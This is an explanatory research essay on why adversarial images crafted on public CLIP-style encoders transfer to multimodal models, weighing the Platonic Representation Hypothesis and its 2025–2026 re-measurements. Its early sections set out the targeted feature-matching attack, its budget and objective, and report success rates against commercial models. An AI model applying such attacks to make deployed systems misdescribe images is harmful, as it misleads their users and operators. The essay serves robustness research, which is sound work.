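# Representational convergence in vision encoders and the transfer of adversarial attacks across model sizes

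## How an attack on one vision encoder can mislead another, and the explanation to be tested

An adversarial image is a picture with small, deliberate pixel changes that make a neural network misidentify its contents. People usually notice little difference. To work out the changes, an attacker normally needs access to the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. But an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others whose weights the attacker has never had, which researchers call transfer.

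Much of the current work on transfer concerns multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and the openly available Qwen-VL. An attacker uses a few small public networks to compute an altered image that makes a far larger commercial model describe something that is not there. One explanation is that networks trained on similar web data represent images in similar ways, and increasingly so as they grow, so an image altered to fool one of them would fool most of them. This explanation combines several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

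### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

The attack targets a multimodal model's vision encoder, the network that turns an image into one or more vectors, each typically a list of several hundred numbers. The vector for an image is its embedding. A single number in an embedding means little, and the useful information is in how embeddings relate to one another. For example, a well-trained encoder gives two photographs of sailing boats embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

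Most of these attacks start from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairs per step. This method is called contrastive training, and an encoder trained this way is a contrastive encoder.

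The CLIP training objective constrains only the similarities between embeddings. Applying the same rotation to all the image and caption embeddings leaves the training score unchanged, so the seventeenth number in an embedding need not represent the same thing in two CLIP encoders trained separately. Both encoders can still give similar embeddings to the same pairs of images. Representational similarity is the degree to which two models match in which images they embed similarly, whatever coordinates each model uses. Convergence is an increase in that similarity as models become larger or more capable.

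### How a multimodal model uses an encoder

LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, has the simplest version of the design. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, an image first passes through CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, a "large" Vision Transformer that works on square patches 14 pixels wide. A learned matrix then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same format as word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, along with the words of the question. The LLaVA model examined in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) divides an image into 576 patches and so produces 576 visual tokens. LLaVA's training adjusted the matrix and the language model but kept the encoder frozen, so any weakness in CLIP's encoder remains in LLaVA.

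CLIP's training compares a single summary vector per image with a caption, but LLaVA's language model receives the vectors for the separate patches. An attack on the summary vector alone targets something the language model never receives directly, which is one reason recent attacks also match patch-level features.

Newer models vary the design. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses a public SigLIP-2 encoder (a later relative of CLIP, from Google) that has been trained further, and compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. Its largest version has 235 billion parameters, about 400 million of them in the encoder. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders of several such families. Google's Gemma 3 has the same frozen 417-million-parameter encoder in all three sizes, while InternVL3.5 moves from a 300-million-parameter encoder to a 6-billion-parameter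 one for its two largest versions. Because a larger multimodal model does not necessarily have a larger encoder, the claim that "bigger models" converge, or resist attack, is ambiguous until one knows which part grew.

### The feature-matching attack

An attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate model. The target model, whose weights the attacker does not have, later receives that image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) also separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. The perturbation budget limits how much any pixel can change. Images commonly store each colour of each pixel as a value from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16, about 6% of the range.

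Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the targeted attack the form on which later work builds. The attacker picks a second image with the content that the target should report, and alters the first image until its embedding resembles the second's. In cosine form:

$$\max_{x'} \; \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

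Here *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one, *t* the chosen image, *f* the surrogate encoder and ε the budget. The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. With several surrogates, the attacker combines their similarities. The attacker finds the changes using the surrogate's input gradient, the direction in pixel space in which a small change moves the encoder's output most towards the goal. Computing this gradient requires the surrogate's weights.

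The attack works almost perfectly on the surrogate itself. Zhao and colleagues paired photographs with unrelated captions and had an image generator draw each caption. They then used CLIP ViT-B/32 to score how well images matched the captions. Untouched photographs scored 0.142, the generated drawings 0.313, and photographs altered to match the drawings 0.302. By this score, the altered photographs matched the captions nearly as well as the drawings did.

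What success looks like on a captioning model is plain from one of their examples. BLIP-2, an open multimodal model, correctly captioned a picture of an armchair in the shape of an avocado. The attackers chose a sketch of a Porsche 911 as the goal. The altered picture still looked like the armchair, and BLIP-2 now returned "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown". (In this example Zhao and colleagues also refined the image by querying BLIP-2 repeatedly, a step that pure transfer attacks leave out.)

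Recent studies automatically convert such outcomes into an attack success rate. The target model captions both the altered image and the chosen image, and another language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score is about 0.5 or above, which roughly means that the captions name the same main subject. This cut-off is a generous convention. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also used a cut-off of 0.8, at which a well-known method built on three CLIP encoders succeeded less than 10% of the time on four of six commercial models. These rates also aren't directly comparable with the "fooling rate" in older work on image classifiers, which Gu and colleagues define as counting only the images that had already misled the surrogate.

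### The fact to be explained

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders as surrogates to alter 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The attack succeeded on 44.5% of the photographs against GPT-5.4 and on 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack succeeded on more than half of their images against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and against Claude Opus 5, though they used two other surrogates besides three CLIP encoders.

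The developers of these commercial models have not disclosed which encoders they use, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap, because the transfer could simply result from the surrogate and target containing the same encoder, or one descended from it. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), images altered by at most 4/255 to mislead OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model, also misled LLaVA, and vice versa. The two have different language models and connecting parts, but both contained CLIP. When the researchers gave the targets CLIP encoders retrained to withstand such changes, the attacks stopped transferring. This locates the weakness in the encoder, but it is no evidence of convergence, because both models used the same encoder.

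Nobody outside the companies can say how close GPT or Claude comes to this case. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes CLIP-style pretraining as the most widely used kind, so some similarity is likely. It also reports that an encoder trained from scratch, with no separate pretraining, matched the best pretrained encoders in a smaller multimodal model and beat them in a larger one, so a frontier developer could reasonably have chosen either approach.

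### Four claims

Suppose that the targets do not simply contain a public CLIP encoder. The explanation from convergence then consists of four claims:

1. Encoders trained on similar web data represent images alike.
2. They do so more as they grow.
3. This likeness extends to altered images.
4. The likeness is what makes attacks transfer.

If encoders become more alike as they grow, and similarity makes attacks transfer, then frontier models should become easier to attack using small public surrogates. This forecast depends on how encoders change with size, but that change isn't needed to explain why attacks succeed today.

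The first two claims became widespread through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued, partly from a comparison of 78 vision models, that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. That comparison and the re-measurements of 2025 and 2026 are the natural test of both claims. Some of the re-measurements suggest that a model's size can inflate the similarity scores.

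Evidence of that kind comes from ordinary images, so it leaves the third claim open. Two encoders could agree about every picture on the web and still respond differently to small pixel changes that don't occur in natural images. For an attack to transfer, a change that moves the surrogate's output towards the goal must move the target's output the same way. This depends on the encoders' input gradients rather than on how they arrange photographs. Studies of which kind of similarity an attack needs can test this claim.

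The fourth claim is causal, and people have often assumed it. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues stated as background, not as a finding, that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target are. Testing the claim requires studies that measure similarity and transfer on the same models. It also requires ruling out at least one other explanation, that changes at 16/255 might amount to a faint drawing of the chosen image, which any competent encoder would detect however it arranges its embeddings. The fifteen multimodal models that Yuan and colleagues attacked can help separate the two explanations, because six of them are open and their encoders come from several families. If the attack transfers because encoders resemble CLIP, it should succeed less often on those whose family, training objective or patch size differs from CLIP's. These differences should matter less if the changes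 work as a faint drawing.

### Two reasons for encoders to be alike

Two encoders may have similar representations because they were trained on similar data with the same objective, or because both are large and capable and there are only so many good ways to represent the visual world. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is the second kind of explanation, since it predicts convergence across different objectives and data. Much of the evidence fits either explanation. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained with the same self-supervised objective (one that needs no labels or captions) tend to have more similar representations, even across architectures, and that similarity also rises with scale and performance.

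Studies that try to separate the factors have often found that training matters more than size. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) grouped 64 vision models by objective, data, architecture and size, and found that the objective determines how consistently similarities between models hold from one set of images to another. It also warns that these attributes tend to go together in existing models, which makes it uncertain which one is responsible. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) concludes from research comparing models with brain responses and behaviour that data and objective often matter more than architecture or scale when other factors are controlled.

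The surrogates show how hard it is to find independently trained encoders. Two of the three that Yuan and colleagues used are OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, and the third was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image–caption pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that LAION-2B's creators filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, so the third encoder's training data depends on a model related to the other two. Agreement among the three is therefore weak evidence that capable encoders arrive at the same representation independently.

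The two readings predict different results for attacks. If shared training explains transfer, a CLIP surrogate should mislead any target with a CLIP-like encoder, small or large, and do poorly against an encoder trained in another way, however capable. The vulnerability of frontier models would then depend on which training recipe their developers choose. If capability explains transfer, attacks should work better on targets with more capable encoders, however those encoders were trained. Larger surrogates should also make better attacks, and each generation of targets should be easier to mislead than the last, defences aside. Telling the two apart requires experiments that vary the encoder's size under a fixed recipe, or the recipe at a fixed level of capability. Attacking a small and a large Gemma 3 does neither, because both use the same encoder.

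## The 78-model study behind the claim that vision models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know things only by their shadows. In the hypothesis, images and captions are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure of whatever produced them. Huh and colleagues proposed this in a position paper, which is mostly argument and a survey of earlier work, with a few new measurements. Their comparison of 78 vision models is the most relevant part to adversarial attacks, because it compares encoders with one another on the same photographs.

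### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Two encoders use unrelated coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare which images each encoder places close together. Take *n* images. For each one, list the *k* images whose embeddings are nearest to it under the first encoder, then do the same under the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of the list that the two encoders have in common, averaged over all the images:

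$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^{f}(x_i)\cap N_k^{g}(x_i)\right|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^{f}(x_i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of image $x_i$ under encoder *f*, excluding the image itself. The score is 1 if the two encoders give every image the same neighbours and 0 if they have no neighbours in common for any image.

An invented example with *k* = 2 shows the arithmetic for five pictures: a sailing boat, a ferry, a lighthouse, a dog on a beach and a wolf in a forest. Encoder A arranges them by subject, with the boats and lighthouse at one end and the animals at the other. Encoder B arranges them by how much water they show.

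| Picture | Nearest two, encoder A | Nearest two, encoder B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boat | ferry, lighthouse | ferry, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Ferry | sailing boat, lighthouse | sailing boat, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Lighthouse | ferry, sailing boat | wolf, dog | 0 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, lighthouse | lighthouse, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, lighthouse | lighthouse, dog | 2 of 2 |

The score is (½ + ½ + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, which is barely better than chance. Each list is drawn from only four other pictures, so two random lists of two would share one picture on average, for a score of 0.5. In general, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1). Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests, so their chance score is about 0.01. A score of 0.3 in their study therefore means that two encoders share three of every ten neighbours,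 about thirty times the chance score.

In the dog's row, the two encoders list its neighbours in opposite orders but still get the maximum score, because order doesn't affect the score. Nor does anything beyond the *k*th neighbour, so two encoders could match on which kitchens look alike but differ on whether kitchens are closer to offices or to forests. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once. Across the 78 models, the rankings from the two scores had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order.

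The choice of measure matters more than that correlation suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA, even between models of the same kind. They mainly found convergence in close neighbourhoods, which is also the part of their result that held up when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* later corrected for model size.

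### The 78 models and the five groups

The sample is less varied than "78 vision models" might suggest:

| Models | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers, from "tiny" to "giant" | 17 | Classifying ImageNet-21k, masked autoencoding, DINO or CLIP, some with fine-tuning on ImageNet-12k |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Image-only contrastive training on ImageNet-1k, Places-365 or one of 9 synthetic image sets |
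| ResNet-18 | 49 | Image-only contrastive training on ImageNet-100, Places-365 or one of 47 realistic and synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 1 | None (random weights) |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, used here in several sizes. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, and DINO learns from images without labels or captions. ResNets are an older design, and the versions used here have 18 or 50 layers. Their contrastive training trained them to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one picture and different embeddings to different pictures. Unlike CLIP's contrastive training, it used no captions.

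Huh and colleagues measured capability with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image-classification tasks that cover everyday photographs, specialised images and structured scenes. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, using at most 10,000 images per task. A model "solved" a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. If the best model got 90% of the answers right, 72% was enough. The measure therefore depends on which models are in the sample, and adding a much stronger encoder would make some solved tasks count as unsolved.

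Huh and colleagues then sorted the models into five groups by the share of tasks solved. Models in the weakest group solved at most 3 of the 19 tasks, and those in the strongest solved at least 16. They averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour scores between models within each group, and groups that solved more tasks tended to have higher averages. They also drew a map that places models with similar representations close together. The capable models form a tight cluster on it, while the weak ones are spread out.

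Even the models in the best group were alike only in a relative sense. The vertical axis of the study's chart ends at 0.40, so two models in that group shared, on average, no more than about four of an image's ten nearest neighbours. That is well above chance, but the models were still far from having a common representation.

The makeup of the sample makes it hard to say how much of the rise is due to capability. Fifty-six of the 78 models were trained on the synthetic and realistic image sets in the last column of the table, each on a different one. The 49 ResNet-18s share an architecture and a training objective and differ only in their training images. The weaker groups probably contain the models trained on artificial patterns, and the stronger groups those trained on large collections of photographs. If so, the strong models may resemble each other partly because they were all trained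 on ordinary photographs, and the weak ones may differ because each was trained on something different. Grouping models by the tasks they solve can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of training data.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), convergence between models trained on the same data could simply mean that the stronger models are better at learning the quirks of that data. Isola, the paper's senior author, and his colleagues were aware of this general problem. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, but in the 78-model study the datasets differ mostly among the weak models.

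The study also does not test the effect of model size. All the ResNet-18s are the same size, as are the ResNet-50s, and only the 17 Vision Transformers range from small to large. For the effect of size, Huh and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and Roeder and colleagues (2021), who observed that similarity rises with both model scale and the amount of training data.

Some of the other work they survey more firmly supports the simpler claim that separately trained encoders are alike at all. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, using a small trained layer to translate between them. A network trained on ImageNet's objects still performed well when joined to one trained on Places-365's scenes. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Joining networks is a stricter test than comparing neighbours, because the second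 network has to be able to use the first one's output.

### Images compared with captions

Huh and colleagues' better-known result comes from comparing vision models with language models that had never processed an image. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, listed each picture's ten nearest neighbours under a vision model, and listed its caption's ten nearest neighbours under a language model. The vision models were the Transformers from the first study, and the language models ranged from 560 million to 65 billion parameters. The neighbours matched more closely when the language model was better at predicting text, and also when the vision model was more capable.

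The scores are low, reaching only 0.16 against DINOv2, a later version of DINO. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of large differences still to be explained. They also found that longer captions gave higher scores than short summaries of the same images. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks the group is wrong, pointing out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions are designed to contain much the same information, unlike most data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend also weakens considerably with a much larger collection of pictures.

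The CLIP results are the most useful part of this experiment for attacks on encoders. CLIP encoders matched the language models more closely than the other vision models did, with scores up to about 0.20 on the charts, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from captions. The match was weaker, with a top score of roughly 0.17, in versions of CLIP trained further to classify ImageNet pictures. Only the training differed between these versions and the originals, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the 78-model study. It favours training as a cause of similarity, at least for similarity to language models. It is less informative about similarity between two vision encoders, which is generally much higher. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that a vision model and a language model are still much less similar than two models of the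 same kind.

### Why capable models might end up alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes, which work together. One is that fewer solutions work when a model has to perform more tasks. A network that only has to tell indoor from outdoor scenes can succeed in many ways, such as by using colour or the presence of sky. Most of those ways fail if it also has to recognise dog breeds, read signs and judge distances. Each new task or training example adds a constraint, so a model trained on much of the internet has to satisfy a great many. CLIP's training fits this account, since matching an image to its caption among thousands amounts to solving many classification problems at once.

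Another cause is capacity. Suppose a best representation exists for a given training objective. A small network may be unable to express it and will instead learn the closest approximation it can, which depends on its architecture. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, so their representations also become more similar to each other. This explains convergence across different objectives only if those objectives have similar best representations, a condition that Huh and colleagues state but don't establish for the objectives in use.

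But greater capacity could also make networks diverge, because a very large network has more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues therefore add a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even when the training objective doesn't require them, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size. The argument depends on this cause more than on the other two, because without it two large networks could give the same answers but represent images quite differently.

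They also offer a mathematical account of where the convergence leads. In an idealised world, consider a network trained to tell pairs of observations that occur together from pairs picked at random. Its best solution makes the similarity of two embeddings equal, up to a constant *c*, to the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

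The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If images and captions each record every event without loss, both kinds of data have the same co-occurrence probabilities, and networks trained on either learn the same similarities. The proof depends on that assumption, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge real images and text violate, since no caption fully conveys a solar eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

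The formula supports the shared-training explanation at least as well as the capability one, because its right-hand side depends on how often things occur together in the data. Two encoders that fit similar web data well should have similar representations for that reason alone, and an encoder trained on data with other co-occurrences should have different representations, however capable it is.

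Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, since a specialised system may find a shortcut of its own. They add that robotics has not shown the same convergence. They also note that researchers tend to build similar models, partly because they want human-like behaviour and partly because some designs suit the available hardware, and that this alone could produce some similarity.

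### Why the pattern doesn't favour small surrogates

The 78-model study found that strong models resemble other strong models, while weak models resemble hardly anything, including each other. This is narrower than the claim that all encoders are becoming alike, which is how people often understand convergence and which would make any public encoder a reasonable stand-in for a frontier one. The bar chart averages similarity only within groups, so it doesn't show how similar weak models are to strong ones. An attack that uses a small surrogate against a large commercial target depends on that similarity.

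The proposed causes of convergence give little reason to expect a close match between a small model and a large one. Huh and colleagues note that a network with a million parameters might represent a dog quite differently from one with a billion. They also suggest that each model's capacity limits how closely two representations can agree, so the smaller model would set the limit.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score makes this exact. Suppose that a final shared representation exists, and that a surrogate shares four of every image's ten nearest neighbours with it. A target that shares seven with the final representation could share anywhere from one to seven with the surrogate, depending on where the two models differ from that representation. A target that reaches the final representation will share exactly four with the surrogate. Moving closer to the final representation can therefore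 make a target either more or less similar to a fixed surrogate, which matters for any forecast based on convergence.

CLIP's Vision Transformers, the usual surrogates, were part of the study's sample and probably belong to its capable groups, far from the ResNets trained on synthetic images. They may well be capable enough to bear some resemblance to a commercial encoder. But the study defined "capable" relative to models available in 2024, and it included none of the undisclosed encoders that attackers now target. If a small CLIP encoder does closely resemble one of those, their common training is a more likely reason than their capability.

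## Re-measurements of convergence in 2025 and 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić show that the similarity score CKA rises with the size of the networks being compared, even when they have nothing in common. A plot of CKA against size can therefore make networks appear to become more alike as they grow when they don't. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem.

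### Why CKA is above zero for unrelated networks

Linear CKA, the most common version, compares two tables, one per network. Each table holds the dot product of every image's embedding with itself and with every other image's embedding. (A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way.) In a wide embedding, one with many numbers, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so the entries for different images are small compared with those on the diagonal, where each image is paired with itself. Any two wide networks will have tables with this pattern, and CKA counts it as agreement.

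A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' embeddings of the same *n* images, one image per row and *d* numbers per image, after subtracting the average embedding. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. Suppose that every number in *X* and *Y* is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the networks are completely unrelated.

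Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers. The sum is zero on average, but its square is *n* on average, because positive and negative values no longer cancel once squared. There are *d*² entries, so the numerator is about *nd*².

In $X^\top X$, each of the *d* diagonal entries is a sum of *n* squares, or about *n*, and together they contribute *dn*² to the sum of squares. The roughly *d*² other entries contribute about *n* each, or *nd*² in all. The total is *nd*(*n* + *d*). The same holds for *Y*, so the bottom of the fraction is also about *nd*(*n* + *d*), and

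$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

The table compares this with the chance level of the neighbour score, *k*/(*n* − 1), for 1,024 images and *k* = 10.

| Width *d* | *d*/*n* | Linear CKA, unrelated networks | Neighbour score, unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The CKA formula and figures are a rough calculation, not results from the paper. Gröger and colleagues prove more generally that the numerator doesn't vanish for unrelated features, and that the resulting baseline grows with *d*/*n*. They also prove that the inflation persists when two networks are somewhat alike. In their example, if the number of images stays fixed and the width keeps growing, measured CKA approaches 1 regardless of the true similarity.

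These widths are realistic, since DINOv2 embeddings range from 384 numbers in the smallest encoder to 1,536 in the largest. By the same formula, two unrelated networks would score 0.27 on 1,024 images at the smaller width and 0.60 at the larger. Real embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their effective width is smaller and their chance level lower. More images also lower the chance level. At width 1,024, using 10,240 images would reduce it from 0.50 to 0.09. But Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare images with captions, and most of the re-measurements kept that number.

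### Layers, and a true zero from shuffling

Depth adds a separate bias. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer one have 288 pairs, while a 40-layer network and an 80-layer one have 3,200, and the highest of 3,200 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues prove that the inflation from reporting the highest score grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the bound is only about a fifth higher for the larger networks. This bias is modest, but deeper models also tend to be wider, so it works in the same direction as the bias from width.

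Their remedy, null calibration, measures what a given pair of models would score by chance. It keeps the first model's embeddings in order and shuffles the second's, so that the embedding of a ferry might sit opposite that of a kitchen. Each model's own geometry stays intact, and only the link between the two is lost. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of chance scores. The threshold τ is the value that only about 5% of them exceed, and the calibrated score is

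$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where *s* is the original score. Suppose that two narrow models score 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20, and two wide models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent advantage of the wide pair is entirely due to width.

When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search, with the same shuffle applied to every layer, because correcting each pair separately and then taking the best still favours deep models. In tests on artificial data, the method gave false positives no more often than the intended 5%, and for CKA it closely matched an existing analytical correction. The method assumes that the images are interchangeable. If many of them came in near-identical groups, the shuffling would have to account for those groups.

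### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of images with captions for all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. They calculated how each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (a version that already corrects for width) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
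| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of score. CKA lost most of its trend, but exactly how much is uncertain. One version still shows a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.45, while the unbiased version shows none, although the two should measure much the same thing once the bias is removed. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much, so the neighbour score's 0.84 is compatible with a small rise from one low value to another.

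From this, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on a common overall geometry. They also argue that models don't agree on how close the neighbours are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA adjusted to count only very close pairs of inputs found no significant agreement between most pairs of models after calibration. This is weak evidence on its own, because the scores before calibration were near 1, which suggests that the adjusted measure was counting little except each image's similarity to itself and had hardly any neighbours to compare.

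In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) test the point more directly. They argue that the contrast between CKA and the neighbour score mixes two differences. CKA covers the whole set of images, while the neighbour score covers only nearby ones. CKA also uses the actual similarity values, while the neighbour score uses only which images are neighbours. To separate these differences, they needed a score that covers the whole set without using the similarity values.

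Another score uses the minimum spanning tree, the 1,023 links that connect all 1,024 images with the shortest total length. The score is the share of links that two models have in common, whatever their lengths. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration, and it closely tracked the neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then made both scores stricter by giving each shared link a weight:

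$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical large distance. τ sets the tolerance and is different from the threshold τ above. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for about 0.39 of a full match, and at τ = 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. The neighbour score kept 39% of its value at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01, while the tree score kept 35% and 6%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, so it is more informative that both scores also rose less steeply with capability. Models seem to agree increasingly on which inputs belong together, but much less on the distances between them.

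Their other conclusion, that agreement extends from neighbourhoods to the whole set, is less well supported. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A tree score that closely follows the neighbour score may therefore mostly measure the same thing. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is only one kind of global structure and others might behave differently.

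### What happens with far more pictures

How local a neighbourhood is also depends on the size of the collection. With 1,024 pictures, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros (the sceptic who spoke to Quanta Magazine) examined this in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections, of up to 15 million captioned pictures, after removing most duplicates.

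Under DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 as the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to a million. But the nearest neighbours differed between the vision model and the language model. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose under the vision model and a caption about the same make of car under the language model. Both matches are reasonable, and in a small collection with only one other car they would have been the same.

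The neighbour score between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, at *k* = 10. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The score held steady only when *k* grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. With a million pictures, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 10,000.

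Koepke et al. conclude that images and text share broad categories but little fine structure. They argue that the local agreement that survived null calibration reflects this same broad overlap, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure. You et al. also used 1,024 images, so their result is open to the same objection.

Studies disagree on whether the trend continues in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 language models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average, and the scores seemed to level off. When they measured capability by text prediction, the trend partly continued. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that the trend persists for newer models if the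 captions are clean and informative. Better captions also raised the scores in Koepke and colleagues' experiments, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words per picture. These results concern language models and are weak evidence about whether larger vision encoders become more alike.

### Does local agreement rescue the hypothesis?

Gröger and colleagues write that their Aristotelian hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Two models with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not always true. The Platonic hypothesis therefore implies the Aristotelian one, and evidence for shared neighbours is consistent with both. They add that their tests can only show whether there is evidence of convergence, because there is no true scale for checking similarity scores.

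The logic is sound, but it also works against the Platonic hypothesis. If the hypothesis implies that overall geometry converges too, then the failure to find such convergence counts against it, at least as a description of current models. A defender can answer that Huh and colleagues predicted eventual convergence and never claimed that networks had already converged. Their paper also already reported that the CKA trend was weak. The re-measurements therefore cast little doubt on what Huh and colleagues measured, but they cast more on the idea that made the hypothesis famous, that of a single shared representation.

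### Comparisons between two vision encoders

Almost all of this evidence compares images with text, including the 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both used. Attack transfer, however, depends on how alike two image encoders are. DINOv2 and CLIP may still agree even if agreement between DINOv2 and a language model collapses, and a trend that survives between images and text may not hold between two image encoders.

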